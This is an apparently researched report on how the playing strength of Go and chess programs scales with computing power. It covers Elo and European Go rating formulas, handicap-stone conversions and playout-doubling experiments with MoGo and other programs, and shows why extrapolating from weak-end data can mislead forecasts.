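# Extrapolating computer Go strength from weak-end data: why measurements across the whole rating range matter

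## How is the strength of a Go or chess program measured?

Research on computer chess began with a 1950 paper by the mathematician Claude Shannon, and the first Go program followed in 1968. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Ke Jie, then the top-ranked Go player, in 2017. Records from these decades show how strong the programs were and how much computing power they used. The records now range from beginner level to beyond champion level, so researchers can check whether data from the weaker programs would have predicted the strength of the stronger ones.

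Forecasts from the lower part of the rating range usually assume that each doubling of computing power will keep adding the same number of points. Suppose a Go program is rated 1,500 on a scale where a champion is rated 2,900, and tests near 1,500 show a gain of 100 points per doubling. At that rate, the program needs fourteen doublings, or about 16,000 times the power, to close the 1,400-point gap. But if the gain drops to 50 points per doubling above 2,200, it needs twenty-one doublings, or about two million times the power. The forecast would then be too low by a factor of 128 because the tests didn't cover ratings above 2,200.

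### Elo ratings

The ratings in that example are Elo ratings. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised the system for the United States Chess Federation. It links the difference between two players' ratings to the share of points each will score, where a win counts one point and a draw half. For a player who leads by d points,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 100 points predicts a score of 64%, a lead of 200 predicts 76%, and a lead of 400 predicts 91%. Every further 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' scores by ten. The formula can also be inverted to convert a score p into a lead of −400 × log10(1/p − 1) points. *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues, 2015) uses this to convert a 60% score into a lead of about 70 points.

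Only rating differences enter the formula, so the scale has no natural zero, and adding 1,000 points to every rating would change no predictions. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) gave perfect play a rating of zero and measured all other players downwards from there. He could do this because he worked with Hex, a connection game that a program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Chess and full-size Go have no known perfect player, so the people who run a rating list have to choose an anchor by convention, and they can move it. At the start of 2012, all the top chess programs on the CEGT rating list lost around 200 points at once, although the programs had not become worse. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, takes the drop as a sign that the list's keepers had adjusted their methods.

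A rating also depends on the pool of players it was measured in, so ratings from different pools are not directly comparable. Enzenberger, Müller and colleagues, in *Fuego*, report an Elo rating of 2405 on full-size boards for Fuego, an open-source Go program from the University of Alberta. That rating comes from CGOS, a server where programs play each other. On KGS, a server with human players, Fuego held the rank of 2 kyu, which the European Go Federation's conversion table puts at 1900. The gap of about 500 points does not mean that Fuego was stronger on CGOS, though differences in hardware and in local ranking habits may account for some of it. The same problem affects top chess ratings. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives the program Stockfish 3547 points in 2021, against a human record of 2882 by Magnus Carlsen. Taken literally,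 the formula predicts that Stockfish would score 98% against Carlsen (own arithmetic), but the two ratings come from separate pools, one of programs and one of people.

The length of a rating scale also depends on which players are included. Cauwet and colleagues measure it by the longest chain of players in which each beats the next at least 60% of the time, and find at least 40 players for full-size Go and at least 16 for chess. They then show that artificial players can make the chain enormously longer. Each of these players has a number, which it encodes in its opening stones, and resigns if it sees a lower number on the board. Each player beats the next almost every time, though all of them play Go very badly. Adding such players can therefore extend the weak end of the scale almost without limit.

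### Ranks and handicap stones

Go players had their own scale long before Elo. Beginners start at around 30 kyu and work down to 1 kyu, then move to 1 dan and up to about 7 dan. Professionals have a separate series from 1 to 9 dan. Clubs and countries award ranks in different ways, so a 2 kyu in one country may be a 5 kyu in another.

The difference between two amateurs' ranks gives the handicap that makes their game even. A 3 dan gives a 1 dan two handicap stones, which the weaker player puts on the board before play starts, and should then win about half the games. For a gap of one rank, the weaker player moves first and White receives no komi, the points White normally gets for moving second. Professional ranks are much closer together, perhaps a quarter to a third of a stone apart. A stone may be worth a different number of Elo points to weak and strong players, so converting stones into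 Elo points needs care.

Handicaps let a program play a meaningful game against a much stronger player, but they don't make a single game more informative. In 2009 an experimental cluster version of Fuego beat Chang Shen-Su, a strong 6 dan amateur, with a four-stone handicap, although the program's KGS rank of 2 kyu called for about seven. Enzenberger and colleagues describe the win as lucky, because Chang had outplayed the program until making one small mistake in the middle of the board.

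### Plies and playouts

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, then judges the positions at the end of each line. A ply is one move by one side, and search depth is the number of plies the program looks ahead. The number of positions grows quickly with depth. In an example from Thompson and colleagues, ten possible moves at every turn lead to 10,000 positions after four plies and a million after six. Real programs examine fewer positions because they skip many bad moves. Grace cites an estimate by the chess authors Levy and Newborn that a program must be six times faster to search one ply deeper, which is about 2.6 doublings of speed (own arithmetic). A strength gain per ply therefore has to be converted before it can be compared with a gain per doubling.

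This approach failed in Go for a long time, partly because there are so many legal moves. The programs that broke through after 2006 used Monte Carlo tree search, which keeps a tree of positions that can arise from the current one. The program moves down the tree, favouring moves that have done well so far, until it reaches the edge of the tree. From there it quickly plays the game to the end, choosing moves by a few simple rules and otherwise at random. It records the winner and updates every position it passed through in the tree. After thousands of repetitions, Fuego plays the move it has simulated most often.

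Each simulated continuation is called a playout, and these programs' computing effort is usually measured in playouts per move. Fuego ran about 2,750 playouts a second on one processor core from an empty 19×19 board, and about 11,000 on a 9×9 board. Grace considers playouts a very good proxy for computing effort. The proxy works best for comparing versions of a single program, since another program may do far more work within each playout.

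### The error in a match result

Whatever the program, its rating comes from a finite number of games. If a player scores p over n games without draws, the standard error of the score is √(p(1−p)/n). To express that error in Elo points, multiply it by the slope of the inverse Elo formula, which is 173.7/(p(1−p)); the number 173.7 is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10. The result is

standard error ≈ 173.7 / √(n·p·(1−p)) Elo points.

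For 100 games at a 50% score, the standard error is 173.7/5, or about 35 Elo points, so a 95% interval extends nearly 70 points in each direction. Reducing the standard error to 10 points takes about 1,200 games. Draws reduce the variance of results, so the formula overstates the error for chess. It suits Go, where a komi that includes a half point usually prevents draws.

| True lead (Elo) | Expected score | Standard error after 100 games |
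|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 35 |
| 100 | 64% | 36 |
| 200 | 76% | 41 |
| 400 | 91% | 60 |
| 800 | 99% | about 175 |

Lopsided matches measure badly, as the last row shows, and a clean sweep gives no finite estimate at all.

Fuego's published self-play results, from matches between two versions of the program, illustrate the formula. Fuego with 16 threads beat Fuego with 8 threads in 69.4 ± 1.5% of full-size games, an Elo lead of 142 ± 12 points (own arithmetic). The published error in the win rate is what one would expect from 1,000 games. On the 9×9 board, the 16-thread version won only 54.4 ± 1.6% of games, a lead of 31 ± 11 points.

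Enzenberger and colleagues also used such results to estimate a rating they could not measure directly. Fuego on 8 cores had 2759 points on the 9×9 server. Moving to 16 cores adds 31 points, and a cluster version beat the 16-core version in 72% of 50 games, which adds another 164, for a total of about 2950. With only 50 games, the last step has an error of 55 points (own arithmetic). Enzenberger and colleagues also warn that self-play tends to exaggerate gains in strength, which playing more games would not correct.

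The forecaster in the opening example needs to know whether the gain per doubling falls from 100 points to 50. With a 100-game match at each end of the range, the difference between the two gains has a standard error of about 50 points. That is as large as the fall itself, so 100 games are too few to detect it reliably. With 1,000 games at each end, the standard error drops to about 16 points.

### What "weak-end data" can mean

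A forecaster who has "data from the weak end" may have any of three things, and they do not substitute for each other.

One source of weak-end data is a modern program limited to little computing effort, such as Fuego with a few hundred playouts per move. This is the cleanest source, because the experimenter can play as many games as needed and change only the effort. But a low-effort version still has the Go knowledge that its developers built in, including any opening book, a hand-built collection of good first moves. Fuego's book for the 9×9 board was worth 60 to 70 points in self-play whether the program ran 12 simulations per move or 48,000. The low-effort version is weak because it searches little, whereas an early program was weak for other reasons too.

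Weak-end data can also mean the early programs in a historical series, but hardly anyone measured their strength. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) could not determine how well the Go program of 1968 played, and could establish only that programs passed human beginner level some time before 1987. Part of her record relies on informed guesses by David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go. Fotland calls the early data poor because programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. Early chess programs did play people, but not often. MacHack, the first to play in a tournament, drew one game and lost four. Five games leave an error of roughly 155 rating points even when the players are evenly matched (own arithmetic).

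A program, even a strong one, can also be measured by its results against weak opponents. Enzenberger and colleagues tested Fuego at different numbers of simulations against GNU Go, an older program that they place several hundred rating points below the best of the time. Such an opponent is useful while the scores stay reasonably close. Once the stronger side wins 99 games in 100, further improvement barely changes the score. The Elo model also fits large rating gaps poorly, as Cauwet and colleagues found.

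### Strength against effort, strength against years

Forecasters extrapolate strength from two kinds of series. An effort series plots one program's rating against the number of times its computing power has been doubled. It often uses a ladder, a chain of versions in which each has twice the computing power of the one below. A time series plots the rating of the best program, or of successive versions of one program, against the date. The hardware and software change between points in a time series, and sometimes the opponents do too.

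Thompson and colleagues plotted the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 against both date and computing power. Ratings rose by 37.6 points a year, and by 242 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, or about 73 per doubling (own arithmetic). Each point in the plot against computing power is a different program, unlike in an effort series, and the programs with more power were mostly also the later ones with better algorithms. Thompson and colleagues find that computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess strength. Grace, who also looked at engines of different dates on equal hardware, thinks hardware accounts for about half of the progress, and calls the estimates very noisy. Although a share of variation is not the same as a share of progress, Grace's figure looks like the safer guide to how much strength extra power alone would add, because a regression on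 power also picks up software improvements made in the same years.

The Swedish rating list SSDF shows how hard it can be to separate gains from hardware and software. In 2008 SSDF doubled the processor speed of its test machines, quadrupled the number of cores and moved to a 64-bit operating system. The average program gained 120 points. At about the same time a new version of the program Rybka took the lead, so the curve of top ratings shows both changes as a single large jump. Testing every program on the same hardware does not fully solve the problem. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, a proposal for an experiment with old and new engines, points out that the measured rate of software progress depends on which hardware is used.

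Whether progress appears to be slowing depends on the scale of the axis. In Grace's example, a chess program gains the same number of rating points each time its speed doubles, but a plot of those ratings against raw speed would flatten out. "Effort" also needs a definition, because programs that learn by playing themselves use computing power both in training and in searching at each move. Jones found in Hex that ten times the training could replace about fifteen times the search.

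An effort series can give a date only when combined with a growth rate for computing power. Thompson and colleagues put that rate at 38% a year for chess programs, so computing power doubles about every 2.2 years. At that pace, the fourteen doublings in the opening example would take about 30 years and the twenty-one about 45 (own arithmetic), if nobody improved the software in the meantime.

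## Is one handicap stone worth the same to weak and strong players?

Go strength is recorded either in Elo points, from matches between programs, or in ranks, often from handicap games against people. In European tournaments, a gap of one rank is worth about 70 Elo points among mid-level kyu players and nearly 190 among the strongest amateurs. A forecaster therefore can't treat the two units as interchangeable, because a straight line in ranks is a curve in Elo points.

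### From ranks to winning chances

The European Go Federation (EGF) rates tournament players on a scale called GoR (Go rating), which resembles Elo but defines one rank as 100 points. A 1 dan has 2100 points, so a 6 kyu has 1500 and a 6 dan has 2600. Because a rank is 100 points at every level, the rating formula needs a separate term for how much a one-rank difference affects the result.

The European Go Database describes the version that the federation used from 1998. Apart from a small correction for rating drift, a player who is D points weaker has

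winning chance = 1 / (1 + e^(D/a)).

If *a* were fixed at 173.7, this would be the ordinary Elo formula. In GoR, *a* falls from 200 at 20 kyu to 70 at 7 dan, because stronger players play more consistently and lose more games at a given rating deficit. The published chance of beating an opponent one rank stronger is 31.7% at 6 kyu, 26.9% at 1 dan and 20.9% at 6 dan.

The federation has since replaced this formula. Its designers had little data in the 1990s, and the European Go Federation's *Rating System Commission* (2020) recommended refitting it to the results of the following twenty years. An email from the federation's secretary, copied into the forum thread *EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020*, announced the new version in April 2021. Docs.rs' *skillratings 0.29.0*, a software library for computing ratings, contains it as code. For a player rated r against a stronger one rated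 s, it amounts to

winning chance = 1 / (1 + ((3300 − r)/(3300 − s))^7).

For a 6 kyu against a 5 kyu, the fraction is 1800/1700. Its seventh power is 1.49, so the weaker player wins 1 game in 2.49, or 40%. The table compares the two versions. The 1998 percentages are as published, and the other figures are this report's own calculations.

| Level | Chance against one rank stronger, 1998 | Same, since 2021 | One rank in Elo, 1998 | Same, since 2021 |
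|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kyu | 37.8% | 44.5% | 87 | 39 |
| 6 kyu | 31.7% | 40.1% | 134 | 70 |
| 1 dan | 26.9% | 35.2% | 174 | 106 |
| 6 dan | 20.9% | 25.4% | 232 | 187 |

The revision lowered the Elo value of a rank at every level, most of all at the weak end. A rank at 6 dan used to be worth 1.7 times as much Elo as a rank at 6 kyu, and that ratio is now 2.7.

Older evidence supports the new figures. Cauwet and colleagues quote estimates by a French player, S. Ravera, from the European database. A 75% winning chance required a lead of 400 GoR points between 20 and 6 kyu, 300 between 5 and 3 kyu, 200 between 2 kyu and 3 dan, and only 100 between 4 and 6 dan. Since 75% corresponds to 191 Elo points, a rank (100 GoR points) was worth about 48, 64, 95 and 191 Elo points in those four bands (own arithmetic). These values are much closer to the 2021 formula than to the one then in force. Aleš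 Cieplý, who designed the European system, had found the same mismatch by 2001 and fitted a curve with exactly the slope of the current formula. He attributed the mismatch to the way tournaments pair players. Dave de Vos, whose analysis led to the revision, came across Cieplý's paper in 2017 and described it in the forum thread *Revised European go ratings*, where he writes as gennan.

Wrong ratings make a rank look less valuable than it is when the formula is fitted to results. A critic in the forum thread *New EGF algorithm implemented* gave an example in which the weaker player wins 20% of games at a nominal gap of 200 points, but a fifth of all games at that gap are really between equals. The weaker player then wins only 12.5% of the games in which the gap is real. The critic later simulated the random part of the rating error, found that it was typically 44 points around 1 kyu, and concluded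 that its effect there was negligible. But ratings are noisier lower down, where a single game can move a 6 kyu by about 34 points, compared with about 7 for a 6 dan (own arithmetic). Noise may therefore explain some of the low value of a rank at the weak end.

Other organisations convert ranks differently. Labelle (2016), in *Elo Win Probability Calculator*, collected their figures per stone:

- about 50 Elo points on the server IGS;
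- 148 for players between 30 and 5 kyu on the server KGS, and 226 from 2 dan upwards;
- a constant 270 or so at the American Go Association, which Labelle considers clearly too much for weak players.

For professionals, he derived a value of 302 rating points per stone from komi statistics. One extra point of komi changes the win rate by about 3.1 percentage points, and he took a stone to be worth 14 points on the board. He calls this a bold extrapolation.

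His 14-point figure also helps explain why a one-rank difference matters more among strong players. Suppose the stronger player finishes 14 points ahead on average at every level, and the final margins follow a bell curve around that average. The 2021 winning chances then imply that the margin's typical distance from the average is about 56 points at 6 kyu, 37 at 1 dan and 21 at 6 dan (own arithmetic). In a game between weak players, one blunder can outweigh the 14-point advantage. A 6 dan makes fewer such blunders, so the same advantage wins more games.

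### One rank a year, or 100 Elo points per doubling

Under the current formula, a program that climbs exactly one rank a year would gain 70 Elo points in the year after it reaches 6 kyu, 106 in the year after 1 dan and 187 in the year after 6 dan. Its steady climb in rank would therefore curve upward on a graph of Elo points.

Suppose two forecasters see only the first of those years, when the program rose from 6 to 5 kyu, and must predict when it will reach 7 dan, which the European scale treats as equal to a new professional. One counts twelve ranks from 6 kyu to 7 dan and predicts twelve years. The other uses Elo points and calculates a distance of 2,800 × log10(1800/600), or 1,336 points, which takes nineteen years at 70 points a year. Both extrapolate in a straight line from the same observation, so the seven-year difference is due only to the unit. With the 1998 formula, the Elo forecast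 would be about sixteen years (own arithmetic).

The rank forecaster is right about this program, but only because the example assumes steady progress in ranks. Suppose instead that every doubling of computing power adds 100 Elo points at all levels. By the current formula, a doubling is then worth about 1.4 ranks at 6 kyu, just under one at 1 dan and a little over half at 6 dan. A forecaster who saw the program gain 1.4 ranks from its first doubling, starting at 6 kyu, and extended that line would expect it to reach 7 dan after eight or nine doublings. It would need a little over thirteen, which takes about 30 times as much computing power as forecast (own arithmetic). On a graph in ranks, its progress would seem to slow, although each doubling still added 100 Elo points.

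A program's rank can also change when the rating scale is revised. The 2021 revision corrected a long decline in European ratings, and the secretary's email describes a 1 kyu player whose rating rose from 1992 to 2068 points, enough to play as a 1 dan. A program as strong as that player would have gained a rank without any change to its code.

### A graph in stones

Nick Wedd's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on computer-go.info, plots the strength of each year's best Go programs in stones, based on their public games against people. Wedd assumes that a stone is worth the same at all strengths and that one amateur rank equals one stone. He also assumes that a professional grade is a third of a stone, with professional 1 dan at amateur 6⅓ dan and professional 9 dan at amateur 9 dan, and that a handicap of n stones counts as n − ½.

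One of his data points comes from the end of 1997, when three Taiwanese apprentice professionals each gave eleven stones to Handtalk, then the leading program. One of the professionals won and two lost. Wedd treats them as amateur 6 dans, so he places Handtalk eleven ranks lower, near 6 kyu. He marks strengths below 7 kyu and above 5 kyu as slightly improbable.

The result is much less definite in Elo points. The gap between 6 kyu and 6 dan is about 1,150 points by the current European formula, roughly 1,900 by the 1998 version, and almost 3,000 at the American association's constant rate (own arithmetic). A forecaster who starts from the Handtalk games has to choose one of these scales to estimate the remaining distance in Elo points, and the choice can change the estimate by a factor of more than two.

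Wedd's first assumption is sound if it only means that ranks add up, so that if A gives B three stones and B gives C three, A should give C about six. The EGF makes the same assumption when it credits a player who takes H stones with 100 × (H − ½) extra rating points at any level. But if "the same meaning" includes winning chances in even games, the European results contradict Wedd's assumption.

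The EGF provisionally makes professional grades 30 EGF points wide, starting from 7 dan, which is less than a third of the width of an amateur rank. Converted to Elo with the current formula, a professional grade is about 60 points wide near the bottom of the professional scale and nearly 100 near the top (own arithmetic), similar to a whole kyu rank. Grace describes the top ranks as closer together than the lower ones, which is true in stones but not in Elo points.

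Wedd acknowledges weaknesses in his data. He treats ranks from different countries and servers as equivalent, and the hardware ranged from two-core laptops at one event in 2014 to 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips for AlphaGo in 2015. Across the whole yearly record, these problems may matter as much as the unit of measurement.

### Doubling Crazy Stone's thinking time

In a small experiment reported in *The scaling of Deep Learning MCTS Go engines*, Laskos had Crazy Stone play itself with ten seconds of thinking time against five. Crazy Stone is a Monte Carlo Go program that had recently added neural networks to judge moves and positions. On a phone, where he put its level at about 3 dan, the version with ten seconds won 58 of 80 games, a lead of 168 Elo points. On a PC ten to twelve times faster, where he put its level at about 6 dan, it won 56 of 80, a lead of 147 points.

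The standard errors are 43 and 42 points, so the 21-point drop between the two levels has a standard error of about 61 (own arithmetic). The results are therefore consistent with a constant gain, a considerable fall, or even a rise. Laskos says only that diminishing returns in Elo points are less evident than in chess.

He then converted the gains into ranks with the 1998 formula and got 0.87 dan at the lower level and 0.63 at the higher. He argues that similar Elo gains amount to fewer ranks at higher levels because each rank there spans more Elo points. The current formula gives about 1.3 and 0.8 dan for the same 160 games (own arithmetic). With either formula, most of the drop in ranks gained comes from the conversion. If Crazy Stone had gained exactly 168 points at both levels, it would still have gained fewer ranks on the PC.

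The two devices offer a rough check on the self-play results. A speed-up of ten to twelve times, or about three and a half doublings, raised the program by three ranks. Those ranks are worth about 434 Elo points (about 125 per doubling) by the current formula and about 615 (nearly 180 per doubling) by the 1998 formula (own arithmetic). The self-play gains per doubling lie between these two rates. If the current formula is right, self-play exaggerated the gain somewhat, as Enzenberger and colleagues warned it tends to, but an error of half a rank in either of Laskos's estimated levels would make the comparison inconclusive.

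Laskos guessed that a doubling might be worth only 0.3 stones near the top of the professional scale, but he still expected Go programs with better software and moderately large hardware to beat people easily. These views are consistent because the best professionals are only a few stones above strong amateurs, so a program can pass them in small steps.

### What each scale is good for

Elo points work well for comparing near equals, as in the self-play experiments with the Go program MoGo, but not for measuring wide gaps. Under the current formula, a 6 kyu would beat a 6 dan in about one even game in 750 (own arithmetic), so nobody could have used even games to measure how far Handtalk was from the Taiwanese players.

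Handicaps can span a large rating gap because they bring the win rate back towards 50%. De Vos considers even games a reasonable local measure of the rating curve but too volatile at large differences to fix its overall shape, so he hoped to use handicap games as long-range benchmarks. The European database held almost 100,000 such games, but it gives no weight to handicaps above nine stones, so eleven-stone games like Handtalk's would not have counted.

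Neither Elo ratings nor ranks measure skill directly. Two Elo gaps are equal when they give the stronger player the same odds of winning, and those odds depend on the format of the contest as well as on the players. In Labelle's tennis example, rating players on best-of-three matches instead of single sets makes small rating gaps grow by half, and using best-of-five matches nearly doubles them, even though the players' skill is unchanged. Ranks measure a gap by the handicap that makes up for it, so the size of a rank depends on the rules and the board size. A pawn is a similar unit in chess, where the stronger player can start the game without one. By Labelle's fitted curve, a pawn is worth about 70 Elo points to players rated 1000 and 230 to players rated 2200.

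The two scales differ most at the top. The current European formula breaks down at 3300 points, or 13 dan, where a single rank would be worth infinitely many Elo points. De Vos takes that level to be roughly perfect play and estimates that a perfect player could give a world champion three or four stones. On his assumption, a program at champion level could gain unlimited Elo points while climbing only those three or four ranks. The 3300-point limit comes from extending the formula beyond the players whose games shaped it, so it is an extrapolation from the weaker part of the range.

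A program that wins half its even games against a champion has reached champion level on either scale. The scales differ only in how far they place a weaker program from that level, and the difference shrinks as the measurements get closer to the target. For the program that climbs one rank a year, the two straight-line forecasts made from 6 kyu were seven years apart. If the forecasts are instead based on its climb from 5 dan to 6 dan, the rank forecast is that it will reach 7 dan two years after 5 dan, and the Elo forecast is about two years and two months (own arithmetic).

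## How much strength did extra computing power buy Go programs at different levels?

Sylvain Gelly, one of the developers of the Monte Carlo Go program MoGo, measured how much strength it gained on the full 19×19 board each time its number of simulations, or playouts, doubled. Its opponent was GNU Go, an older program that Fuego's developers used for a similar test. Gelly fixed the total number of simulations MoGo could run in each game, so processor speed didn't affect the results. With one million simulations, which took about three minutes per game on a two-core computer of the time, MoGo won half its games. Gelly then tested two, four and eight million simulations, and summarized the gain as about 100 Elo points per doubling.

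The figures below come from his even games. The Elo columns are this report's own calculations, and the standard errors treat the starting score of 50% as exact.

| Simulations per game | Games | MoGo's score | Lead over GNU Go (Elo) | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | not stated | 50% | 0 | – |
| 2 million | 120 | 60.8% | 76 | 76 ± 32 |
| 4 million | 400 | 79.3% | 233 | 156 ± 39 |
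| 8 million | 386 | 83.9% | 287 | 54 ± 32 |

The average gain is 96 points, with a standard error of roughly 8 to 12 depending on how many games produced the starting 50%, so Gelly's summary holds. The individual gains are much less certain. A constant gain of 102 points per doubling fits his results well, but a gain that falls from 130 to 100 to 70 fits them equally well (own arithmetic). Over the next two doublings, the constant gain would add about 200 points and the falling gain about 50. A forecaster can't determine which to expect from three doublings with a few hundred games each.

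Gelly also let GNU Go play Black with handicaps of one to five stones. These games allow an estimate of how many stones would have made each contest even, counting n stones as n − ½ as the European system does. By this measure, MoGo gained about 2.0 stones from the first doubling, 0.6 from the second and 0.7 from the third (own arithmetic). The first doubling therefore appears to help most in the handicap games, but the second appears to help most in the even games, although the programs and the effort were the same. Gelly himself put the gain at a little less than one stone per doubling. He was surprised that his results disagreed with programs' ratings on KGS, where they play people.

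### Fifteen doublings on the 9×9 board

Don Dailey, another computer Go programmer, covered a far longer range in 2008. He used the 9×9 board, where games are quick, and ran them on computers lent by volunteers. He tested MoGo, which was then among the best programs, and FatMan, which was much weaker. According to Grace, he made the starting versions about equally strong by giving MoGo 64 playouts per move and FatMan 1,024. He then doubled the playouts from one version to the next, and set the rating scale by giving GNU Go 1800 points.

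In *Is Rémi correct?*, McIntyre (2008) forwarded Dailey's ratings for MoGo's lower levels to the GNU Go developers. In *Computer are strong?!*, the forum user topazg lists the ratings for the higher levels by thinking time, assuming 10,000 playouts per second. The two lists overlap and together cover fifteen doublings of computing power. The table groups these doublings in threes. The playout numbers and gains are this report's own calculations.

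| Playouts per move | MoGo's rating, start to end | Gain per doubling, full study | Gain per doubling, against GNU Go only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 to 1,024 | 688 to 1554 | 289 | 236 |
| 1,024 to 8,192 | 1554 to 2058 | 168 | 102 |
| 8,192 to 65,536 | 2058 to 2470 | 137 | 101 |
| 65,536 to 524,288 | 2470 to 2757 | 96 | – |
| 524,288 to 4.2 million | 2757 to 2959 | 67 | – |

In the full study, doubling the computing power added less than a quarter as many rating points at the top as at the bottom. A forecaster who had seen only the first row, with its 289 points per doubling, would predict that MoGo needed just under five doublings to go from 1554 to 2959. It needed twelve, so the forecast of computing power would be too low by a factor of about 140. A forecast from the second row, starting at 2058, would be too low by a factor of 12, and one from the third row, starting at 2470, by a factor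 of about five (own arithmetic).

The gain from a single doubling of playouts is too erratic to use on its own. The three successive doublings from 4,096 to 32,768 playouts added 87, 212 and 77 points. A forecaster who measured only the middle one would have thought that returns were rising.

The last column of the table comes from a separate test in which each version of MoGo played 500 games against only GNU Go. Dailey ran it because Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, suspected that games between versions of one program distort their ratings. From 1,024 playouts upwards, the gain stayed at about 100 points per doubling for six doublings. In the full study, the gain fell over the same six doublings and kept falling over the next six, but the GNU Go results alone would have given good grounds for extrapolating in a straight line.

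The GNU Go test was also less precise at its upper end. MoGo won 95% of its games with 65,536 playouts, and the published interval for that version's rating runs from 60 points below the estimate to 72 above it. The interval for the version that scored 52% is 28 points either way. A moderate fall in the gain from extra playouts could therefore have gone undetected.

Dailey also found a case where extra computation may not have helped. He had set GNU Go to level 10 in the separate test and to the less demanding level 8 in the full study. When he began repeating the test at level 8, one of MoGo's weakest versions scored 3%, down from 5%, which made level 8 look stronger than level 10. Weston Markham, another member of the mailing list, recalled the same pattern in older versions of GNU Go. The evidence is weak because the difference of two percentage points has a standard error of about one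 point (own arithmetic).

Fewer written details survive about FatMan. Grace reads both programs' curves as showing diminishing gains of around 100 points per doubling. FatMan needed sixteen times as many playouts as MoGo to start at the same strength, so a similar bend in its curve suggests that the flattening was not specific to MoGo.

Players who looked at Dailey's figures disagreed about where the flattening begins. Mike Novack, writing in the same thread as topazg, thought the strongest programs had already passed the point where doubling the time raised them by one level. topazg had expected little difference between 3 and 30 seconds per move, so the ratings surprised him. MoGo gained 190 points between 6.5 and 26 seconds, and another 300 by seven minutes. topazg saw clear flattening only from about seven minutes upwards, but the gain per doubling had already been shrinking, from an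 average of 95 points over the first two doublings to 75 over the next four (own arithmetic). Novack was right that the curve was flattening, although doubling ordinary thinking times still added a useful amount of strength.

### Can 9×9 results stand in for 19×19?

Most of the long series come from the small board because games on it take less computing. Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues (2010) compared the two board sizes directly in *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search* by having MoGo play against a copy of itself with half as many simulations per move. The conversion to Elo points is this report's own and uses the published errors.

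| Simulations per move | Score on 9×9 | Gain on 9×9 (Elo) | Score on 19×19 | Gain on 19×19 (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 against 1,000 | 71.1% | 156 ± 1 | 90.5% | 392 ± 6 |
| 8,000 against 4,000 | 68.7% | 137 ± 2 | 84.5% | 295 ± 4 |
| 32,000 against 16,000 | 66.5% | 119 ± 7 | 80.2% | 243 ± 4 |
| 512,000 against 256,000 | 61.0% | 78 ± 1 | 58.5% | 60 ± 12 |

On 9×9, each doubling of computing power gained about ten points less than the one before, throughout the table. These figures agree fairly well with Dailey's. If the gains for the missing doublings are evenly spaced between the measured ones, the self-play gains average 147, 119 and 88 points, compared with 168, 137 and 96 over the same ranges in his study (own arithmetic).

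On 19×19 the gain started two and a half times as high and fell much faster. Extending the gain from the first doubling in a straight line would predict that MoGo gains about 3,100 points between 1,000 and 256,000 simulations. Filling in the missing doublings evenly gives about 2,000 (own arithmetic). Dailey saw similarly large gains at the weak end when he tested his program Lazarus on 19×19. Starting from 1,024 playouts, each version rarely lost to the one with half as many. He thought the advantage might be shrinking at higher levels, but he stopped the test because finding out would have taken too much computer time.

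Bourki and colleagues faced the same difficulty. If their published errors are standard errors, the first 19×19 score is based on about 9,500 games and the last on only about 840 (own calculation). Games for the last score also used 256 times as many simulations per move as games for the first. The low end of the curve took the least computation to measure precisely, but it is the least relevant to strong play.

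Longer games may explain some of the difference between the boards. A slightly better player has many more moves in which to pull ahead on 19×19, just as a longer tennis match favors the better player in Labelle's example. This would widen the Elo gap between two versions of MoGo even if the difference in the quality of their individual moves were the same on both boards. It would not explain why, by 256,000 simulations, the gain on the large board had fallen to or below the gain on the small one.

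A common way to apply 9×9 results to 19×19 was to assume the same curve, shifted toward more computing power. In topazg's thread, a user called liquido found that his program completed playouts 4.68 times faster on 9×9, close to the 4.46 ratio between the numbers of points on the two boards. topazg therefore moved Dailey's ratings two doublings to the right and concluded that one stone per doubling was a reasonable rule for normal thinking times. He called this a rough calculation and suspected that 10,000 playouts would judge a 9×9 position better than a 19×19 one. Novack disagreed, arguing that the accuracy of a statistical sample depends mainly on its size and only slightly on how many possibilities there are to sample from.

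MoGo's games against GNU Go suggest that topazg was right to worry. On 9×9, MoGo drew level with GNU Go at about 2,000 playouts per move. On 19×19, Gelly's figure of a million simulations per game is about 8,000 per move if MoGo makes 125 moves (own arithmetic). The increase was larger in other tests of a Monte Carlo program. To keep the same winning rate against GNU Go, that program needed about three times as many simulations on 13×13 as on 9×9, and about three times as many again on 19×19. Since each simulation also takes longer on a larger board, it needed about 32 times as much thinking time per move on 19×19 as on 9×9. These comparisons are valid only if GNU Go is equally strong on every board, which nobody had established.

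The 19×19 curve is too steep in the middle and too flat at the top to be a delayed copy of the 9×9 curve. If a 19×19 program needed nine times as many simulations, its gain at 16,000 simulations would match the 9×9 gain at about 1,800, which is near 150 points, but Bourki and colleagues measured 243. At 256,000 simulations the gain would be about 110 points, but they measured 60 (own arithmetic).

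Extra computing power produces much more similar gains on 9×9 and 19×19 when GNU Go is the opponent. From the point where MoGo drew level with GNU Go, three doublings gained 310 points on 9×9 in Dailey's test and 287 on 19×19 in Gelly's, each with a standard error of about 25 (own arithmetic). In self-play, the 19×19 gains over Gelly's range average about 236 points per doubling, compared with the 96 he found against GNU Go. This gap is consistent with Coulom's report in the forum thread *Go questions* that improvements to Crazy Stone measured against another Monte Carlo program were usually worth half as much, or less, against GNU Go. How well 9×9 results predict 19×19 results can therefore depend on the kind of opponent.

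Programs also reach the ceiling on playing strength much sooner on small boards. Dailey tested Lazarus against GNU Go on a 5×5 board with a komi of 24.5 points, so Black had to take the whole board to win, which is possible with perfect play. At about a million playouts per move, Lazarus won all 25 of its games as Black and lost all 25 as White. Its score could not rise above 50% unless GNU Go made a mistake as Black. The 9×9 results were less extreme, but any flattening there may come partly from a nearby ceiling, which a program on 19×19 would reach only at a much higher level.

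### More processors

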